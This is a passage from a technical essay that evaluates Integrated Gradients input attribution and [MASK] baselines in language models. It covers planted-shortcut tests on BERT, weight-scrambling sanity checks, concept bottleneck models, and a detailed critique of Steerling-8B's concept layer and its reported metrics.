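- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first gives the label.

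None of these tokens occurred in the original texts. Bastings and colleagues copied random texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels to match, which made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not indicate the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test sets where every text contained a shortcut, the BERT models trained on the modified data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The other words in a text could still affect the logit, but the results were very similar when every shortcut contradicted the text's original label.

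The table gives the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked first, or in the first two places when the shortcut was a pair of tokens. Each figure is an average over the three datasets. Integrated Gradients used the joint path with 100 steps.

| Method | Target | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, [MASK] baseline | logit | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
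| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | logit | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | logit | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, [MASK] baseline | probability | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | probability | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | probability | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input | either | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
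| Length of the gradient | either | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With the logit as the target, [MASK] did at least as well as the zero baseline in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This is good evidence for [MASK] over zero, because the test never masks anything. But even the best version of Integrated Gradients did far worse than the length of the plain gradient. It put the single token first in 99% of the IMDB reviews, but in only 71% of the SST2 sentences and 69% of the Wikipedia comments.

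Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed the results by at most 0.02 when [MASK] was the baseline and the logit was the target. The extra steps helped noticeably only when the probability was the target and the token-in-context shortcut was used, which raised the figure from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB. Like a concept activation, a probability changes mostly on a short stretch of the path, so capturing the change takes more steps. The better results for the logit are a reason to use the sigmoid's input, rather than its output, as the target for a concept.

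With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients matched gradient times input to two decimal places in every test, for both targets and both step counts. This may be because BERT rescales the vector at each position to a standard size right after the embeddings. If the path shrinks the whole vector towards zero, the rescaling cancels the shrinkage, so the output barely changes along the path and the tokens rank in the same order at every step. A path from [MASK] also changes the vector's direction, which the rescaling can't cancel.

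For the two-token shortcuts, Integrated Gradients often found one token and missed the other. With the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, finding both meant reading down its ranking to about the 110th token on average, compared with the second token when ranking by the gradient's length. The joint path can produce this pattern, as in the earlier example where "capital" scored zero although the output depended on it. Bastings and colleagues did not test the one-token path or mask occlusion, which should give both tokens a high score if the model handles [MASK] sensibly.

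The closest method Bastings and colleagues tested is LIME, which masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. With 3,000 masked copies of each text, LIME scored 0.97, 0.65 and 0.72 on the three kinds of shortcut, better than Integrated Gradients with a [MASK] baseline. LIME did better still when it replaced tokens with BERT's unknown-word token instead. The researchers suspect this is because fine-tuning includes the unknown-word token but not [MASK]. If so, fine-tuning on partly masked text could improve the results for [MASK].

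The ranking of methods also depends on the architecture. On an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, Integrated Gradients from the unknown-word token averaged 0.84 and the gradient's length averaged 0.61. All these figures come from a single training run per model.

### Known answers in generative models

Planting a shortcut is harder in a model that writes text, so researchers have mostly used puzzles whose structure determines which part of the prompt matters. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters lists of examples in which all but one fit two rules, and the remaining, decisive example fit only one. For example, turning "aa" into "aaaa" fits both adding two letters and doubling the letters, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" fits only adding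 two. They fine-tuned the models on each task, kept only the questions that the models answered correctly, and checked whether each method gave the decisive example the highest score.

Blocking the model's attention to one example at a time generally worked best. Ye and colleagues find this unsurprising because nobody can solve the puzzle without the decisive example. The length of the gradient often beat Integrated Gradients here too, and gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models. Integrated Gradients was at a disadvantage, though, because it used a zero baseline and explained the probability of the correct answer, while the other input attribution methods explained the difference between that probability and the probability of the answer under the wrong rule.

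*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives an example in which Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave too much weight to words early in the context and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the meaning. The paper's explanation is that points near the baseline are unlike any input from training and have large gradients. This is only one example, and the judgement that "Columbia" was decisive comes from the meaning of the text.

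As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test that applies Integrated Gradients from a [MASK] embedding to a generative model and compares the scores with a verified answer. The nearest is by Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*. They use DiffuGPT-M, a masked diffusion model adapted from GPT-2. For a chosen layer and denoising step, their method works as follows:

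1. Run the model on the real prompt and save the layer's activations.
2. Mask the whole prompt, keep the response as it is, and save the activations again.
3. Integrate the gradient along a straight line between the two sets of activations, using 12 points.

Because the path runs through hidden states rather than token embeddings, the scores are harder to interpret. By a middle layer, the state at the position of "France" also contains information from other words, and some of the prompt's effect has already moved to the response positions. Completeness holds for the sum over all positions, so the scores at the prompt positions alone may not add up to the prompt's total effect.

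One of Aswal and Hudelot's tasks asks which of two categories something belongs to, given a list of facts such as "every A is a B". Only one chain of facts leads to the correct answer. The target is the log-probability of the correct answer sentence minus that of the same sentence with the wrong category. On the 286 questions the model got right, the positive scores fell on the correct chain well above chance, and more than on random sets of facts of the same size.

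But the chain is the solution to the puzzle, and they did not verify that the model followed it. The last fact in the chain names the correct category, so a model that only matched words could give a similar result. The scores also rose towards that last fact, which could happen whether the model followed the chain or matched words. In the 69 questions that the model got wrong, the scores were higher for the facts it cited. But where those facts differed from the correct chain, the scores did not distinguish between the two.

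*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) takes the right answers from grammar, using real sentences annotated with the words that determine whether a verb should be singular or plural. This brings the test closer to natural text, but a model can choose the right verb form for the wrong reason. If it relied on a nearby noun that happened to have the same number as the subject, a faithful attribution would highlight that noun and score lower. The test has no equivalent of the second check by Bastings and colleagues, that a model without the shortcut performs at chance.

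### Models with known circuits

A circuit is a set of internal components that carries out a task, such as identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. Researchers usually identify circuits by intervening on components, so a circuit used as the known answer for attribution still depends on the choice of replacement. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) re-evaluates Integrated Gradients on MIB, a benchmark of 12 task-model pairs with models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark intervenes on all but the highest-scored components and measures how much of the difference between two logits remains. This deletion test evaluates scores for components, so it doesn't show whether scores for input tokens are correct.

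*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a form of Integrated Gradients to find circuits in masked diffusion models. These models would allow a [MASK] baseline, but the paper deliberately avoids one by comparing pairs of prompts that differ in the words that determine the answer and have [MASK] at the same positions. This keeps the number of masks constant, which is sensible because Piskorz and colleagues found that extra masks alone can lower accuracy. The paper keeps the 1,000 highest-scored connections for each task but doesn't treat them as a complete circuit, so they can't serve as a known answer.

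The missing test would be fairly simple to run. One could fine-tune a masked diffusion model on prompts in which a planted token determines the answer, randomly masking the prompts during training, and then compare the joint path with mask occlusion.

### Scrambling the model's weights

Another kind of test requires only that an explanation change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. An attribution method that gives nearly the same picture throughout can't be explaining what the model learned. They also compared explanations for models trained on the real labels with explanations for models trained on randomly shuffled labels.

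Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in its scores after several blocks of layers were scrambled, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the scores kept their signs, the correlation between the rankings before and after scrambling fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled.

The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between input and baseline. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the score of pixel $i$ is

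$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$$

For example, an image might have four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, compared against a black baseline. A model with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 gives scores of 0, 0, 0.54 and 0.40. A model with random weights of 0.5, −0.7, −0.3 and 0.6 gives 0, 0, −0.27 and 0.48. The third pixel's scores have opposite signs, but a picture of the absolute scores shows the same two bright pixels for both models.

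Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already made this point in a reply to an earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They observe that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero in every model, which pushes the correlation of absolute scores towards 1. Leaving them out lowered the correlation to about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by each of two random vectors gives two results with a correlation of 0.42, so multiplying by the image accounts for practically all of the remaining correlation.

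The multiplier matters less for text, because a token's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding dimensions. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, scrambled a BERT sentiment classifier and found that the median similarity between the old and new scores was close to zero. They attribute this to positive and negative terms cancelling in the sum. The multiplier still influences the absolute values of the scores. When the entries of the gradient are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the score $(e_i - m)\cdot g_i$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s\,\lVert e_i - m\rVert$. In a scrambled model, a word whose embedding is twice as far from [MASK] therefore gets twice the absolute score on average, whatever the word means.

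In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned how much the test can establish. A picture of a single digit has only one thing to highlight, so a trained and a random network may both correctly highlight it. They built tasks with two objects per image, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, gave clearly different pictures for trained and random networks. They did not test Integrated Gradients.

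*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise gets an excellent score on the scrambling test, because two noise patterns never resemble each other. Scrambling a layer can also leave much of the model's behaviour intact, in which case a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. Many networks have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, and in one such network the outputs before and after scrambling remained clearly correlated. Transformers have skip connections too, so the objection extends to language models. In the same paper, several methods that do badly on the scrambling test beat Integrated Gradients in occlusion tests on images.

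Passing the scrambling test therefore shows only that a method doesn't ignore the model. Integrated Gradients passes on BERT, but it could pass just as easily with a badly chosen baseline.

### Concepts that depend on the wrong part of the input

The closest evidence for concept activations comes from images. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts from the input, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). One such model identifies bird species from 112 concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used Integrated Gradients with a random noise baseline to attribute these concepts to pixels, which is the image counterpart of the token-to-concept integral.

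In images where the model had predicted the concept correctly, the scores for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. Two other gradient methods also missed the leg.

The training labels may explain this. Every photograph of a species carries the same concept labels, so a model that recognises a species by its head can predict the colour of its legs without looking at them. A faithful attribution should then highlight the head. Highlighting the legs would look more convincing, but it would hide the fact that the concept doesn't detect what its name suggests. Such a model could fail on a bird with an unusual leg colour, and high scores on the head reveal that risk.

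A poor attribution method could also produce the same pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods may be poorly suited to this task. Nobody deliberately made the concepts depend on the head, so the right answer is unknown. Covering the legs and checking whether the activation changes would help decide between the two explanations.

They do have separate evidence, which doesn't rely on attribution, that a concept activation can contain information beyond the concept it is named after. They trained models to predict the severity of arthritis from X-rays through a single concept. Models that learned the concept and the final prediction together had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept. A model that received the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, so the jointly trained activation must have contained information about severity beyond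 the concept itself. Models that learned the two stages separately showed little sign of this, with errors of 0.58 to 0.79. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes a training penalty that removes such extra information from a concept.

Text concepts carry a similar risk when their labels cover whole passages. If most passages labelled "legal language" also mention companies, the model can learn to activate the concept on company names. High scores for those names would then be correct, and masking the names would show whether the activation depends on them. For a stricter test, researchers could plant a token only in passages with the label, confirm that it activates the concept in unrelated text, and check whether the token-to-concept integral ranks it first.

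## A model trained for the method: Steerling-8B

Guide Labs appears to be the only developer that has trained a large language model with a [MASK] baseline for attribution in mind. Its model, Steerling-8B, is therefore the best available test of the method outside small classifiers. However, it is only one case, and Guide Labs made almost all the measurements itself.

### Design and training

Pretraining covered 1.2 trillion tokens, and a second stage called mid-training added 150 billion. Madsen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. Like LLaDA, Steerling-8B learns to fill in [MASK] tokens, but it works through text in blocks of 64 tokens. A short question and the start of its answer usually share a block, so tokens in the answer can change how the model processes the question.

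The concept layer has 33,732 named concepts, 101,196 discovered ones and a residual. The names come from a labelling system called Atlas. A 24-billion-parameter language model first tagged 44 million short passages with free-form phrases. Madsen and colleagues grouped these tags into concepts, trained a smaller model to recognise them, and then used it to label the roughly 11 billion passages in the training corpus.

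Each label applies to a whole passage, usually about 150 tokens of web text or 256 of mathematics or code, so the labels can't be used as ground truth for token-to-concept scores.

Steerling-8B is weaker than most models of its size, though many of them used several times as much training compute. The instruction-tuned version averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA.

### A question about savings

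The main example in the paper by Madsen and colleagues is the prompt "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" The model replies that this is not an easy choice and gives a numbered list covering risk and diversification. Three panels then explain one passage of the reply. The third lists similar passages from the training data, which Madsen and colleagues present as evidence of similarity, not of cause.

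The token panel shades each word of the question according to its Integrated Gradients score. It shows no numbers, so readers can compare the words by eye but can't check whether the scores sum to the correct total or whether each score matches the effect of masking that word.

In the concept panel, the largest contributions come from "Risk and Danger" (0.017) and "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011), followed by "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094), "Small Number Representations" (0.0085) and "Second-Person Address" (0.0064). The first three fit the subject, and the other two reflect how the reply is written.

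These numbers are surprisingly small. If they are in logits, as the formula for concept contributions implies, the largest would change the odds of a token by less than 2%. If they are shares of a total, the five concepts together make up only about 5% of it. Either way, the ranking identifies the strongest concepts, but they may account for little of the reply.

The panels also don't show which words activated which concept. "Small Number Representations" might respond to "one" in the question or to the numbers in the reply's list. The difference matters because Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model learned to separate spelled-out numbers from digits. The token-to-concept integral could identify the words responsible, but the example doesn't include it.

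### Agreement with interventions

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Both are relative to a chosen set of interventions, such as masking any single prompt token.

Agreement means that the scores predict what an intervention does. Let $\Delta\ell_y$ be the observed change in the logit and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ the change that the scores imply. The condition is

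$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat\Delta\ell_y| \leq \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance set in advance. For splitting a logit into concept contributions, Madsen and colleagues set $\xi$ to zero. They give no value for input attribution.

When one token is masked, the one-token path's scores meet the condition automatically, apart from numerical error, because each score equals the effect of masking its token. The joint path's scores may not meet it. In the earlier example of $4a + 6ab$, masking "France" lowers the logit by 10, but its joint-path score is 7. Masking both "France" and "capital" also lowers the logit by 10. The joint-path scores add up to this amount, while the one-token scores add up to 16.

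Each path is right about one intervention and wrong about the other. To see the general pattern, let $t_i$ run from 0 when token $i$ is [MASK] to 1 when it is the real token, and suppose that tokens interact only in pairs:

$$\ell_y = c + \sum_i a_i t_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\, t_i t_j$$

The joint path gives token $i$ a score of $a_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i} b_{ij}$, and the one-token path gives it $a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} b_{ij}$. Now mask a group of tokens $G$ and predict the drop by adding up their scores. The errors are

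$$\text{joint path: } -\tfrac12\sum_{i\in G,\ k\notin G} b_{ik} \qquad\qquad \text{one-token path: } \sum_{i<j,\ \text{both in } G} b_{ij}$$

Joint-path scores are inaccurate when the masked tokens interact with the remaining tokens, while one-token-path scores are inaccurate when the masked tokens interact with each other. For a single token, joint-path scores meet the condition only if half of that token's total interaction with the rest of the text is within $\xi$. Summed over the whole prompt, they are exact by completeness. Real logits also contain more complicated interactions, so joint-path scores also depend on how the model treats blended embeddings.

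Agreement on the joint path therefore has to be measured. One way is to compute the scores for a sample of prompts, mask each token in turn and compare the results. The masking also gives the mask occlusion scores, which better predict the effect of masking one token, so the joint-path scores aren't needed for that purpose on these prompts. The test is useful if it shows that joint-path scores are close enough to use on long prompts, where occlusion takes a lot of compute.

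### Interventions the model was trained on

The method is valid only if the model was trained on the altered inputs or its developers explicitly regularised it for them. For masking whole tokens, the case that Steerling-8B meets this condition is much stronger than it is for an ordinary BERT classifier, but its coverage of the altered inputs is uneven.

Madsen and colleagues kept the masking rate of each block between 5% and 95% in pretraining and mid-training. When rates are spread evenly over that range, as in mid-training, about one in 370 blocks of 64 tokens contains exactly one [MASK], and about one in 1,600 is fully masked. If they were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, both figures would be one in 65. Still, 150 billion tokens make over two billion blocks, so the model was trained on more than a million of each kind.

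Long prompts are a harder case because, at these rates, a 640-token prompt has a negligible chance of containing exactly one masked token across its ten blocks. The chance of it containing none is also negligible, so even the unaltered input to the subtraction is unusual for these two stages. Instruction tuning covers both cases because it uses the full range of rates and masks the prompt too, though it uses far less data.

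### What the metrics measure

Madsen and colleagues track four interpretability metrics. The first, which they call concept contribution, is a share of the logit and not the contribution of a single concept, so it appears here as the concept share:

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

It compares the named concepts $\hat k$ and discovered concepts $\hat u$ with the residual $\varepsilon$, averaged over predictions on held-out text.

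| Metric | Better | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept share | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Independence loss | lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept–word alignment (1 to 5) | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

**Concept share.** The residual supplies between 11% and 15% of the total magnitude, which is more than Guide Labs' software documentation suggests by calling it a "small correction term". The larger problem is that the share counts named and discovered concepts together. Training pushes the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out of the hidden state, so they can make up for bad named concepts. In the earlier toy model, where $h = (2, 1)$ and a meaningless named concept supplies $(0, -0.9)$, the residual is zero and the concept share is 1 if the discovered concepts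 supply $(2, 1.9)$.

**Independence loss** measures how much the named and discovered parts vary together. It rose by 85% in post-training, so the chat version separates the two least cleanly. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may behave differently in conversations than in ordinary documents. When the two parts overlap, a named concept and a discovered one can carry the same information, and a token's attribution score for the named concept then captures only part of the token's influence.

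The concept loss is an average over all 33,732 named concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. On a passage with seven labels, a model that assigned every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002, so at this precision the figure is little evidence of how well the model predicts concepts.

Guide Labs gives a more informative number for detection, an AUC of 96.2%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen text with a concept gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen text without it. It is a strong result, but when a concept is rare, most of the flagged texts can still be false alarms. A detector with this AUC could catch 90% of the texts that contain a concept and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If one text in 1,000 contained the concept, fewer than 1% of the flagged texts would contain it.

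**Alignment** is a language model judge's rating of how well a concept's name and description match the output tokens that the concept promotes most. The rating covers the concept's effect on the output, not the prompt tokens that activate it.

None of the four metrics uses scores for input tokens. Madsen and colleagues also applied them to next-token models with a concept layer, which have no trained [MASK]. When extrapolated to the compute used for Steerling-8B, the concept share is 0.915 for both kinds of model, and alignment is higher for the next-token models, at 4.20 against 3.87. Good values on these metrics therefore can't be evidence for the [MASK] baseline, and neither can the finding that all four improve with more compute.

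The company's other publications don't report a test of the token scores either. In March 2026, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* left the full evaluation of attribution to future work. In June, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) introduced a chat product built on the model and listed input attribution as a future feature. The August paper gives the formula and the savings example but doesn't compare the scores with the effect of masking. The weights are public, so outsiders could make that comparison.

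### Removing the residual

Two experiments removed the residual, with apparently conflicting results. Guide Labs switched it off in the finished 8-billion-parameter model and found only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a residual, and it did much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible continuation of a text, it scored about 0.31 instead of 0.36 (guessing gives 0.25).

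The results are compatible because the models were trained under different conditions. The smaller model had to learn everything through the concept layer. The finished model usually had a residual during training, but it was switched off at random, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, often enough for the model to work without it. Switching off the residual is therefore a fair intervention on the finished model by the standard of validity.

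The small effect shows that the residual does not account for most of the model's performance on those tasks. But the discovered concepts remained in place, so the result doesn't show that the named concepts account for most of it. Switching off each group of concepts separately would give a better idea of what each contributes.

### The case against the concept layer

Steerling-8B has drawn little outside criticism so far. In a short post on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, one critic objects that the training loss pushes concept activations to match labels, so the model could look interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The critic calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", an informal name for training a model on the output of the tools used to inspect it.

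The analogy is loose, since Steerling-8B gets no reward for hiding anything and the labels only describe the text. But the architecture supports a sharper version of the objection. The three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so deleting the concept layer from the finished model would leave every logit unchanged. Ismail and colleagues wrote that the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but in the released model part of a prediction can bypass the concepts through the residual.

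Madsen and colleagues accept that a split can be exact and still "practically vacuous" if the residual dominates. Their definition of an inherently interpretable model therefore requires, besides agreement and validity, that the concepts be part of the computation, that each description be accurate, and that the concepts account for a stated share of the prediction. They use training in three ways to meet these conditions.

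The first is supervision, which ties each named concept to labelled passages. In a test of the names for 34 concepts, participants saw only the words that were unusually frequent in passages with a given concept. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the Atlas names 3.98 on average, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled text, but the participants never saw the model's activations.

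The second is protection against leakage, where an activation carries information that its name doesn't cover. During pretraining, the labels replaced the model's own activations every time at first and half the time by the end. In a smaller model, letting that share fall to zero cut alignment from about 3.7 to 2.6. Mid-training phased out the substitution, because no labels are available when people use the model, and alignment held steady. No reported metric measures leakage directly, as testing whether the "sports" activation predicts an author's gender would.

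The third is pressure on the residual. Training switches it off at random and teaches the discovered concepts to absorb it. Judging by the concept share, this seems to have worked, but that evidence is limited because discovered concepts can absorb anything.

Training a small model on randomly shuffled concept names would be a stronger test of the reply. If its concept share matched a normal model's, we could infer nothing about meaning from the share. The shuffling should sharply reduce both alignment and detection of the real concepts.

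### Does steering show that concepts matter?

The most direct evidence that concepts causally affect the model's output comes from steering, which adds a concept's vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts and used a language model to judge the results.

| Condition | Concept present (0 to 2) | Text quality (0 to 2) |
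|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering clearly puts the concept into the text, which contradicts the strongest reading of the forum post. But the effect of adding a concept doesn't show what that concept contributed to an ordinary reply. Mid-training also included phases that taught the model to respond to steering, so the last row partly reflects that training.

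For roughly a third of the concepts in the pretrained model, mainly less frequent ones, adding the concept's own vector at any strength failed to raise its activation. The vector that a concept adds to the hidden state can evidently differ from the pattern that activates the concept, so a concept whose vector promotes sensible words may still respond to unexpected prompt tokens.

The effect of removing a concept is harder to interpret. Plant and Guo asked the model to describe a computer scientist and got a text about a man. After they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description was gender-neutral. But in the method Madsen and colleagues describe, suppressing a concept also lowers the logit of every output token it promotes. That alone could remove the gendered words, even if the concept had not contributed to them in the original text.
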